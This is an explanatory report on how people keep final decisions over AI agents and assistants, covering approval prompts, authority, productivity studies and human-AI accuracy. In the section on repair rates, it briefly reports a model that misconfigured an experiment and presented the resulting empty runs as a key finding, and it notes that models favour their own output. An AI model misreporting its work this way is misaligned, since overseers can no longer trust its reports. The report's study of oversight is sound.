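# Human final decisions in AI-assisted work and the limits on automating irreversible actions

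## What it means for a person to make the final decision

In much AI-assisted work, software drafts, recommends or acts, and a person decides whether the result takes effect. For example, a radiologist signs a report that a program drafted, or a programmer decides whether a coding tool may run a command. That person is the final decision-maker, and people usually call the arrangement keeping a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where an operator had to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where someone had to authorize consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's corrections became training material. The paper also points out that having an overseer doesn't guarantee reliable oversight.

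An AI assistant produces drafts, answers or recommendations for a person to use. An AI agent has tools that let it act, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing assistants as responding to specific prompts and agents as pursuing a task on their own once someone gives them a goal. A tool is a function the model can invoke, such as "delete record", and a tool call is a request to run that function with specific details, such as "delete record 48213". The model writes the call and ordinary software carries it out, so a company can have a person review the call before it runs.

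### One job, four steps

Suppose a retailer has 60,000 customer records and knows that some customers appear twice, usually because they changed their email address and signed up again. In one instruction, an employee tells an agent to remove the duplicates and email the affected customers.

The agent first reads the database, comparing names, addresses and past orders. It then proposes what to delete by listing, say, 1,200 pairs of records that look like the same person and marking which record in each pair to keep. It also drafts the email. Finally, it deletes the other 1,200 records and then sends 1,200 emails.

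That list includes a father and son, both called Peter Novak, who live at the same address. If nobody notices that they are two customers, the son's record and order history will disappear, and one of the men will get a confusing email about it.

The four steps carry different risks. Reading the database doesn't change it but does expose personal data to the agent. A proposal is only text. Deleting the record changes the company's own data, but a backup may restore it. Sending the email is the most clearly irreversible step, because the email leaves the company and no one can take it back once the customer has read it.

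Developers already have a rough vocabulary for these differences. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside parties. Deleting a record is safe to repeat, for example, because a second deletion does no further harm, but sending an email is not. A program can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, and the standard treats an unlabeled tool as destructive, unsafe to repeat, and in contact with outside parties. But the labels are only hints, and a tool from an untrustworthy source can be labeled read-only and still delete files.

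The Model Context Protocol lets the model choose which tool to invoke, but its specification recommends that a person always be able to deny the call. Developers usually provide this control through an approval prompt, which pauses an agent until a person allows or refuses a particular action. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* explains the process with the example of cancelling a customer's order. The model decides to cancel the order and writes the call. The software then records an interruption and saves the state of the run instead of executing the call. A person approves or rejects the call, immediately or much later, and the same run resumes where it stopped.

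### Five roles and what each can still prevent

The employee could stand at several points in this job. Which mistakes she can still catch depends on where.

She might make each decision and carry it out herself, choosing among the agent's recommendations. The agent acts as an assistant with no delete tool. For each pair of records, it offers to merge them, keep both, or ask the customer. She picks an option and does any deleting. In this role she can prevent any error on the list, including the one involving the Novaks. She can't as easily correct omissions from the list, because she doesn't see the duplicates that the agent missed or the options that it never offered.

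When a person approves an action beforehand, the agent has already chosen it and she only answers yes or no. She can still block any deletion or email, but how much that protects against mistakes depends on what the prompt contains. She has no chance of noticing that two Peter Novaks are different people if the prompt is "Remove 1,200 duplicates?", but a very good chance if it is "Delete Peter Novak, born 1994, and keep Peter Novak, born 1961?" *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single call. However, asking about every record leads to approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows repeated prompts.

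Alternatively, the agent runs while she watches with a stop button, which can only prevent actions the agent hasn't taken yet. At ten deletions a second, the whole list is gone in two minutes, and she would have to read very fast to save the younger Novak's record. But she could well stop the emails if the agent sends them after the deletions.

A review after the run lets her repair some of its errors but comes too late to prevent them. She can restore the record from a backup, write to the son, and correct the matching rule before next month's cleanup. That may be good enough for the deletions, but she can't unsend the emails and can only apologize for them.

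Finally, she can set rules in advance: never delete a record when the birth dates differ, never touch an account with an order in the past year, send no more than fifty emails without asking. If software outside the model enforces them, these rules apply to every record, however fast the agent works, and don't weaken with fatigue as a person's attention does. But they block only the actions she anticipated. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended, and the difference matters most in this role. For example, an agent with permission to delete customer records might also delete dormant accounts, which no rule forbade but nobody requested.

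Other researchers divide the roles differently. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, include a category for co-planning, where the person and the agent work out the plan together before anything runs. In this report's terms, that falls somewhere between choosing and setting rules. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort users into operators, collaborators, consultants, approvers and observers, according to how much the agent does without them. An observer's only control is an emergency off-switch. They also argue that a developer can choose the user's role separately from the agent's abilities, for example by having a very capable agent stop and ask at every step or letting a weak one run unattended.

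The employee can also take on more than one role in the same job. She might set limits before the agent reads anything, approve the deletions, and check a sample of the emails the next day.

### In the loop and on the loop

People use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them more precisely, by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without her contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and she can prevent, change or override it.

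Choosing and approving are in-the-loop roles, while watching live, reviewing afterwards and setting rules are on-the-loop roles. Baum and Laux separate the last three by timing. Someone watching live can change the decision in progress, someone reviewing afterwards changes later decisions, and someone setting rules shapes which decisions are possible. A review counts as live watching if the person can act before the output takes effect, regardless of how many hours have passed. For example, an agent might queue its emails overnight for someone to review in the morning before any are sent.

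The distinction matters most where two designs look almost alike. In one, the agent asks permission to delete something and waits for an answer. In the other, it announces that it will do so in thirty minutes unless someone objects. If the employee is at lunch, only the second agent goes ahead with the deletion. Baum and Laux treat this as a difference in kind, whereas an older scale of automation levels puts the two designs on neighboring steps, as if the second only gave the machine a little more freedom.

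The vocabulary isn't settled. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively, and uses "AI in the loop" where a person keeps the final say. Baum and Laux would call many of the systems in the first group "on the loop". A reader who sees either phrase in a policy or product description will learn more by asking what happens when the person does nothing.

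Baum and Laux also make the stronger claim that oversight proper is always an on-the-loop role, because someone who must click before anything can happen is part of the process and so is badly placed to judge it from outside. The claim has some merit, since an employee who approves merges all day has a stake in keeping the queue moving. But it depends partly on how one defines oversight, and an approver who reads each pair and refuses the bad ones has reduced the risk under any definition. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, though with some conflict between them. An approver who has stopped reading is the greater concern. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) states that a gate people pass as a matter of routine supplies no oversight.

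### Formal and effective authority

A person can be in the position to make the final decision without actually deciding anything. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), an economics paper about companies, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In AI-assisted work, a person has formal authority when an action requires her signature, and real authority when she can see a problem and stop the action.

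Their model shows why the two come apart even when everyone behaves sensibly. A superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior knows the answer, she picks her favorite project and gains B. If she doesn't, and he does, she approves his suggestion, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his preferences match hers. Her expected payoff is

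EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of the effort she puts into learning. She keeps the right to overrule him throughout. Yet he settles the matter with probability (1 − E)e. Take E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, numbers chosen only for illustration. He then settles 81 percent of cases and she settles 10 percent, and in the remaining 9 percent neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. Every approved project has her signature on it.

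In the model this rubber-stamping is rational, since an uninformed superior who overrode her subordinate would probably choose something worse. But this depends on the assumption that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, which may not hold for software. An agent that has confused two Peter Novaks may propose that merge as confidently as the other 1,199. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which applies the distinction to AI in organizations, makes authority depend on who can evaluate the outputs and recognize the exceptions, which in this example means noticing that the two Novaks are different people.

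*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for the employee's authority to be effective. She needs causal power, meaning that some action of hers would avert the harm. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to recognize the risk and know what to do about it. She needs self-control, which includes the ability to stay focused on the task. And she needs fitting intentions, since someone who only wants to clear the queue will not use the other three. A stop button that doesn't work gives her no causal power, and neither does an objection that the organization ignores by default; the paper calls these "pseudo-options".

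A program can have a formal approval step without a person deciding anything. In OpenAI's sample code for developers, the program prints the name of the pending action and approves it on the next line without asking anyone. The code is a demonstration, and a developer would replace that line.

### A fast reviewer and a distant manager

A reviewer who clears 400 proposed record merges in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. She has full formal authority, because no record disappears until she clicks, but with so little time it is unclear whether the decision is hers.

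Whether 72 seconds is enough for the Novaks depends on how the review is set up. If her screen shows the two records side by side with the differing birth dates marked, and refusing takes one click, it is ample. If she has to look up birth dates in another system, write a justification for each refusal, and explain to her boss why she cleared fewer cases than her colleague, she will understandably approve nearly everything. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior likewise endorses projects she would have rejected with more time to look. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that keep up only the appearance of control "fictional human oversight" and asks organizations to test reviewing power explicitly. A simple test would be to slip a known bad merge into the queue and see whether it gets approved.

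The manager has a different problem. He has all afternoon and full power to cancel the job, but he sees only a one-paragraph summary in which the agent reports that it found 1,200 duplicates and no conflicts, and that the emails are ready to send. The same agent missed the difference between father and son, so he can't find the mistake in its summary, however carefully he reads. Baum and Laux hold that effective oversight requires being able to assess the system at least partly independently of it, and the manager can't do that until he opens some of the records himself or has someone else do it.

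He still makes part of the decision. He can judge whether the company should be cleaning up its records this week and whether the email is likely to annoy people, and the summary may tell him enough for that. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to each action. By that standard, he has effective authority over whether the cleanup goes ahead, but only formal authority over whether record 48213 is a duplicate. If the company later treats his signature as proof that someone checked that record, he may be held responsible for an outcome he could not meaningfully control, a risk the same paper warns about. This risk has led to demands in law and ethics for "meaningful human control", which means that the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome.

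Any company that hands its customer records to an agent has to find out three things: whether the person improves the list or it would be just as good, and finished sooner, without her; which actions should wait for her decision; and what she needs in order to judge them. If every action has to wait, she ends up like the reviewer with 72 seconds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's work into monitoring, assessing, deciding and intervening. In the Novak case, she has to notice the two birth dates, realize that a real customer is about to lose his history, know that she may refuse, and have a button that stops the deletion before it runs.

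## Speed and quality of work when a person checks and decides

An AI assistant can draft in two minutes what would take a person an hour, but whoever has to decide whether to use the draft spends time that the two minutes leave out. She has to explain the task, wait, read the result and sometimes fix it. A simple time account adds this up:

assisted time = P + V + rR

where P is the time for prompting and waiting, V is the time for review, r is the share of outputs that need repair, and R is how long a repair takes on average. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. If prompting and waiting take 10 minutes, review takes 15, and three outputs in ten need a 40-minute repair, the average is 10 + 15 + 0.3 × 40 = 37 minutes. If review takes 30 minutes and half the outputs need a 50-minute repair, the average is 10 + 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 minutes, and she would have done better to write the thing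 herself.

The assistant may draft equally fast in both cases. In the second, she would break even if she could review in 25 minutes instead of 30 without missing anything, so how long checking takes can determine whether the assistant saves any time.

This arithmetic assumes that review finds every fault. If the employee in the first example instead skims for 5 minutes and catches only half the faulty outputs, her average falls from 37 minutes to 10 + 5 + 0.15 × 40 = 21. But 15 percent of her outputs now go out faulty, and if each takes a colleague or customer two hours to deal with, that adds 18 minutes per task. The total is then 39 minutes, slightly worse than careful reading, but a company that times only the employee records a saving of 16 minutes. A speed figure is therefore of little use without some measure of the work's quality after she hands it over.

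Even P varies widely. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measured how much text people wrote and read while working with a model, counting what they read at half weight. Among travel plans in the top quality band, the lowest count was 854 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the highest was 60,324, about 70 times as many. Token counts don't measure time directly, and the travel-planning sessions used older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In sessions with low counts for their quality, the model tended to ask its clarifying questions early, so the user had less to correct later.

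### Customer service and consulting

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 customer support workers at a company that introduced a GPT-based assistant in stages in 2020 and 2021. The assistant suggested replies and the worker decided what to send. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average, with most of the gain among newer and less skilled workers. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved barely changed on average. The assistant may have passed on the best workers' habits to the others, who had more to learn from them, which would fit the data.

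In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment with an AI assistant that Alibaba built in 2023 for customer service workers on its shopping site Taobao. The site was getting about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, and the worker could send the text, change it or ignore it. Workers with access finished chats sooner and got better ratings. But there was no significant change in how many customers came back with the same issue within three days, suggesting that about as many problems stayed unsolved.

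The average also hides worse results among the best workers. Although they had the final say over every message, workers who had been in the best-rated fifth before the experiment got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back within three days. Taobao's workers handle several chats at once. When the top performers used the assistant in a chat, they spent longer away from that chat and replied more slowly, and more customers got back in touch within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted routines that already worked, but they can't prove it. Reading time may be another reason, since someone who already knows the answer still has to read the suggestion and gains little from it.

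The choice of task mattered more in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, run in 2023 and published in a journal in 2026. They gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and compared them with colleagues who worked without it. On tasks within the model's competence, the consultants with AI worked faster and better. On a task chosen because it lay outside that competence, they did worse than those without AI, a result that Imai and colleagues list among the main negative findings in the field. In the time account, r had jumped, but the consultants could not see this on the screen. They could easily have spent as long on review as before and still let the wrong answer through.

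Few experiments measure the total time a task takes, including the time spent fixing the AI's mistakes. A trial by Stewart and colleagues, who work for Figma, comes close. It tested Figma Make, a tool that produces screen designs from written instructions. The researchers asked 50 product designers and 50 product managers to make the same three changes to a social media app, and gave half of each group the tool. A moderator stopped the clock only after confirming that the result matched a reference image, so participants had to spend time fixing a bad draft instead of submitting lower-quality work. Among people who completed the tasks, those with the tool took about 20 percent less time. Most of that gain came from the product managers. The designers showed no significant saving overall, and saved time only on the hardest task.

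In most of these studies, the assistant speeds up less skilled workers the most. They may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong, which would be a problem for a company that wants a competent person to check the output.

### Developers who believed they were faster

Studies of programmers provide the most evidence on speed, but their results are also the most confusing. Cui and colleagues pooled randomized trials with 4,867 developers at three companies, using the 2022–23 version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of code as the developer typed. According to Stewart and colleagues, developers with Copilot completed 25 percent more tasks, with larger gains for less experienced developers.

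METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, reports the opposite result for experienced developers using early-2025 tools. In its first experiment, 16 open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks with AI took 19 percent longer. This estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

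The developers thought that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. METR puts their average error at 40 percentage points, even though they were professionals judging work they had just done. Perhaps reading and correcting a draft feels easier than writing one, even when it takes longer. Whatever the reason, a company can't rely on staff estimates to measure how much time AI saves.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 developers from the first and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

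METR judged these numbers unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing from the experiment. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. AI saves the most time on such tasks, so the experiment probably understates the speedup. Another developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation.

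Task times were also hard to measure, because developers who ran several agents at once would work on something unrelated while they waited, and then couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The 19 percent slowdown was measured among people who knew their own projects well and were using early-2025 tools, so it is a poor guide to the effect of late-2026 tools.

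METR next ran a survey, which has the drawback of relying on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers responded. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two can differ because people change which tasks they do. For example, a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for her data can truthfully report an enormous speedup even if her project hardly needed the dashboard.

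METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know about the earlier misjudgment, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026) tries to avoid the dropout problem by letting everyone use AI, so having to give it up is no longer a reason to refuse. Participants all had the same job, making a model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the study compares a newer model with an older one, it does not measure the speedup over working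 without either. The result is also unusually easy to check, since anyone can time a script, and the saving may be a good deal smaller on work that somebody has to read closely.

### More code for someone to read

Microsoft could observe its engineers on a larger scale than METR could. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed them from January to April 2026 as they took up two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They counted merged pull requests, which are packages of a developer's code changes that have been accepted into the shared code, usually after a colleague has reviewed them.

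The researchers used engineers who never adopted the tools to estimate how much the early adopters would have merged without them, because nobody assigned the tools at random. The adopters merged 24 percent more than that estimate, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent. When the researchers applied the same method as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found no effect, which is evidence that the adopters' output wasn't already growing faster. The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference small enough to be chance. Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24 percent is the additional gain from command-line agents.

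The same engineers merged 50 percent more in weeks when they used the agents on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues rightly don't attribute this difference to heavy use, because the tasks may also have been easier in those weeks. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

The waiting part of P can take up little of a person's working time even when it lasts for hours, according to one principal-level engineer's account. A coding assignment often took five to ten clarifying prompts, plus several more to report errors, and each round lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The total was at least an hour or two, but the engineer spent the waits reviewing other people's work or sitting in meetings. Whether this is efficient depends on how well someone can switch between tasks. The best chat workers at Alibaba also switched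 away while using AI, and their customers noticed.

The number of merged pull requests measures output but not the value of the work. An engineer can triple the count by splitting one change into three. METR distinguishes the speedup on tasks people already did, the speedup on new tasks they take up because AI makes them easier, and the gain in value, and finds that the three can differ substantially. One Microsoft engineer was pleased to have split a huge test project into five files, a job the engineer would never have attempted before. That work may have been overdue maintenance or unnecessary, but it would add the same amount to the count in either case.

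More pull requests also mean more reading. Suppose a team's reviewers have 50 hours a week for 100 pull requests, or 30 minutes each. If the number of pull requests rises by 24 percent and the hours stay the same, each one gets about 24 minutes. The team could compensate by finding more hours, keeping changes smaller, or having software do part of the review. The Microsoft study measured merges, so it doesn't show which of these happened, or whether reviewers read faster.

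Showing directly that AI-written code gets less review would require data on reviewers, namely minutes per change, comments per change, and faults found later. The evidence from developers who write code with AI is mixed. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite some experiments in which developers spent considerable time verifying AI output. One engineer they surveyed thought the tools suited senior developers, who can break work into small pieces and check each for "correctness, completeness, and sanity", but was less convinced about juniors.

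A study by He and colleagues found a more worrying result in open-source projects that adopted the 2024–25 versions of Cursor, an AI code editor. Output rose at first, but the gain disappeared by the third month. According to Stewart and colleagues' summary, the code had got worse, and the accumulated faults slowed later work. This resembles the case of the employee who saved 16 minutes by skimming but took up someone else's time. The result doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the code less carefully, since a careful reviewer can still approve code that works now but is hard to change later. The Microsoft gain lasted longer, with newer tools, but four months of merge counts might not reveal a decline in quality.

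### How much of the output needs repair

The remaining term, r, depends on the standard that the person applies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task.

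*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which covered six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own draft is probably not a good way to shorten the review.

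At Epoch's standard, then, every output needed some repair, so r was 1. The models could still be useful, because a repair can be short, but R and V become decisive, and both depend on the kind of fault. Fable 5.1 produced a chart crammed with too much information, which a designer can see at a glance. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, set the limit on the length of the tested models' answers so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer who reads only the write-up will be misled. To catch the error, she has to ask why so many runs came back empty and check the settings, which means redoing part of the research.

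Sometimes repairing the output means starting over. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 write an article from data he supplied and gave it two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all. The result was readable but had so many small errors that he preferred to rewrite it from scratch. When that happens, R is the full 60 minutes of the original task, and the assistant saves time only if P + V is less than (1 − r) × 60. If half the outputs have to be redone and prompting takes 10 minutes, she saves time only if she can tell whether an output is usable in less than 20 minutes.

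The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newest models do substantially better than their predecessors, and by mid-2026 the best matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects. On the other projects, the client would still need someone to fix or redo the work.

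Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Some charts are still bad, but a person can usually see the problem in a basic chart in seconds and ask for another.

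## Whether a person and an AI together decide better than either alone

A person who checks an AI's answers can correct its mistakes, but she can also overrule it when it is right. Her final decisions improve the results only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

Researchers distinguish augmentation, where a person with AI performs better than the person alone, from synergy, where the two together also perform better than the AI alone. Suppose an insurance clerk judges 70 percent of claims correctly by herself, the AI judges 90 percent correctly, and the clerk with the AI's advice reaches 85 percent. That is augmentation of 15 points but not synergy, because the AI alone would have made fewer mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that augmentation can still be the right test where law, ethics or safety rules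 out full automation.

### When a final decision helps

Let p be the probability that the AI is right, a the probability that the person keeps its advice when it is right, and o the probability that she replaces it with the correct answer when it is wrong. Then

joint accuracy = pa + (1 − p)o

The term pa is the share of cases where the AI is right and she keeps its answer, and (1 − p)o is the share where the AI is wrong and she corrects it. A clerk who accepts everything has a = 1 and o = 0, so the joint accuracy is p, the same as the AI's alone. If she ignores the AI, she scores the same as she would alone. If she tosses a coin each time to choose between her answer and the AI's, her score is on average halfway between the two. To do better than both, she needs some idea of when the AI is wrong.

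Suppose a = 0.95 and o = 0.3, so she rejects one right answer in twenty and fixes three wrong ones in ten. If the AI is right 73 percent of the time, the joint accuracy is 0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 77.5 percent. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 88.5 percent, and the company would do better without her. She reviews equally well in both cases. This is what happens to 10,000 claims:

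| AI's accuracy | Wrong answers she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 810 | 365 | 77.5% |
| 90% | 300 | 450 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 30 | 495 | 94.4% |

A better AI leaves her fewer mistakes to find and more right answers to spoil. She helps as long as (1 − p)o is larger than p(1 − a), which is the same as

p / (1 − p) < o / (1 − a)

The left side is the AI's odds of being right, and the right side is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 for this clerk. She therefore improves on the AI only if it gets fewer than six answers right for every one it gets wrong, which is an accuracy below about 86 percent. If the AI were 99 percent accurate and she still fixed three errors in ten, she would have to reject fewer than one in 330 of its right answers to improve on it.

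The formula treats all errors as equally bad. With the 90 percent AI, the clerk corrects 300 wrong answers and makes 450 correct ones wrong, so she is still worth having if each error she corrects would have done more than one and a half times as much harm as each error she adds. That could easily be true if she mostly approves families' fire claims that the AI wrongly refused and the errors she adds are mostly small overpayments.

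It also doesn't distinguish claims she has private information about. If a customer told her on the phone why two invoices have the same number, she can correct an answer that looked right from the file. Her o may be much higher on such claims than in an experiment where she and the AI see the same documents.

Both a and o can change with p. A better AI makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones may be harder to spot. She may also come to trust it more, which raises a and lowers o. At the extreme, this becomes automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Suppose that with the 90 percent AI she now has a = 0.99 and o = 0.1. The joint accuracy is 90.1 percent, so she no longer lowers accuracy, but she raises it by only 0.1 percentage points.

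Few experiments are long enough, or suitably designed, to detect this kind of drift. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes as they use the tool. They recommend separately measuring the effect of the advice when someone first sees it, its effect after long use, and how well the person decides once it is removed.

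### What happened on average

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. They extracted 370 effects and expressed them as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. This puts results from tasks as different as classifying images and predicting house prices on one scale.

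People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64, which is medium to large. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, with an average effect size of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The average experiment therefore resembled the insurance clerk's case, with augmentation but no synergy.

Synergy varied with the type of task, averaging −0.27 when people chose among fixed options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effects came from creative tasks and their average could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work contains more routine parts that a person can hand over, such as the boilerplate in a document. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision,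 and the person then chose between the two answers.

Synergy depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. It averaged +0.46 when people outperformed the AI and −0.54 when the AI outperformed people. A possible reason is that a person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of these systems, and someone good at a task is probably also good at noticing bad advice about it.

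In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, participants did different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. At classifying birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. By the formula, they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's wrong answers about the birds, and more if they rejected any of its right ones.

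These results are dated, since the experiments predate most of the models people use now. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average of −0.23 is a poor predictor of what would happen in any particular office.

Some of the losses may come from the design of the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) re-analysed all 74 papers. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants received this feedback.

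Synergy averaged +0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Perhaps explanations mainly make advice more persuasive until people learn how often the AI explains wrong answers just as well. But the +0.30 comes from only 24 effects, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could account for the gap.

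Feedback at work is often slow or missing. A clerk who wrongly refuses a claim may hear about it from the customer's lawyer, but if she pays a fraudulent one, she may never find out. A company that wants her to learn when to overrule the AI would have to investigate a sample of claims and tell her the results.

A statistical method can also combine the person's answer with the AI's. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when such a method merges independent judgments from people and AI. The clerk would then give her opinion without having the final say.

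Studies of generative AI show much the same pattern as the older ones. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, and checked samples of 30 papers themselves at each stage. The October 2026 results cover 1,955 effects from 420 papers. Augmentation averaged 0.53, and synergy averaged −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. But only 171 of the effects came with a test of the AI alone, so in the great majority of these comparisons nobody can tell whether the AI would have done better without the person.

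Results were better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 meta-analysis had found some sign of this, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance. The newer evidence is still a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways that affect the results. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models much less capable than those of late 2026.

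### Physicians with a chatbot

In late 2023, 50 US physicians took part in a trial that became well known because those given a very good AI adviser failed to benefit from it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases adapted from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus, and the other half had only conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

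The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so the model may have made no difference. The model alone scored 92 percent on the cases.

The physicians had to question the chatbot themselves, without training, and never received the answers that scored 92 percent. Five of the 25 had never used such a model. For the test of the model alone, the researchers had refined a prompt over several rounds and entered it with the full text of each case. Although some physicians may have rejected good advice, others may never have obtained it. Goh and colleagues suggest prompting as an explanation, but the trial didn't test it.

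The 92 percent result is also weak evidence of how the model would do with a patient, because clinicians had already taken the history, ordered the tests and summarized the findings. Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a physician.

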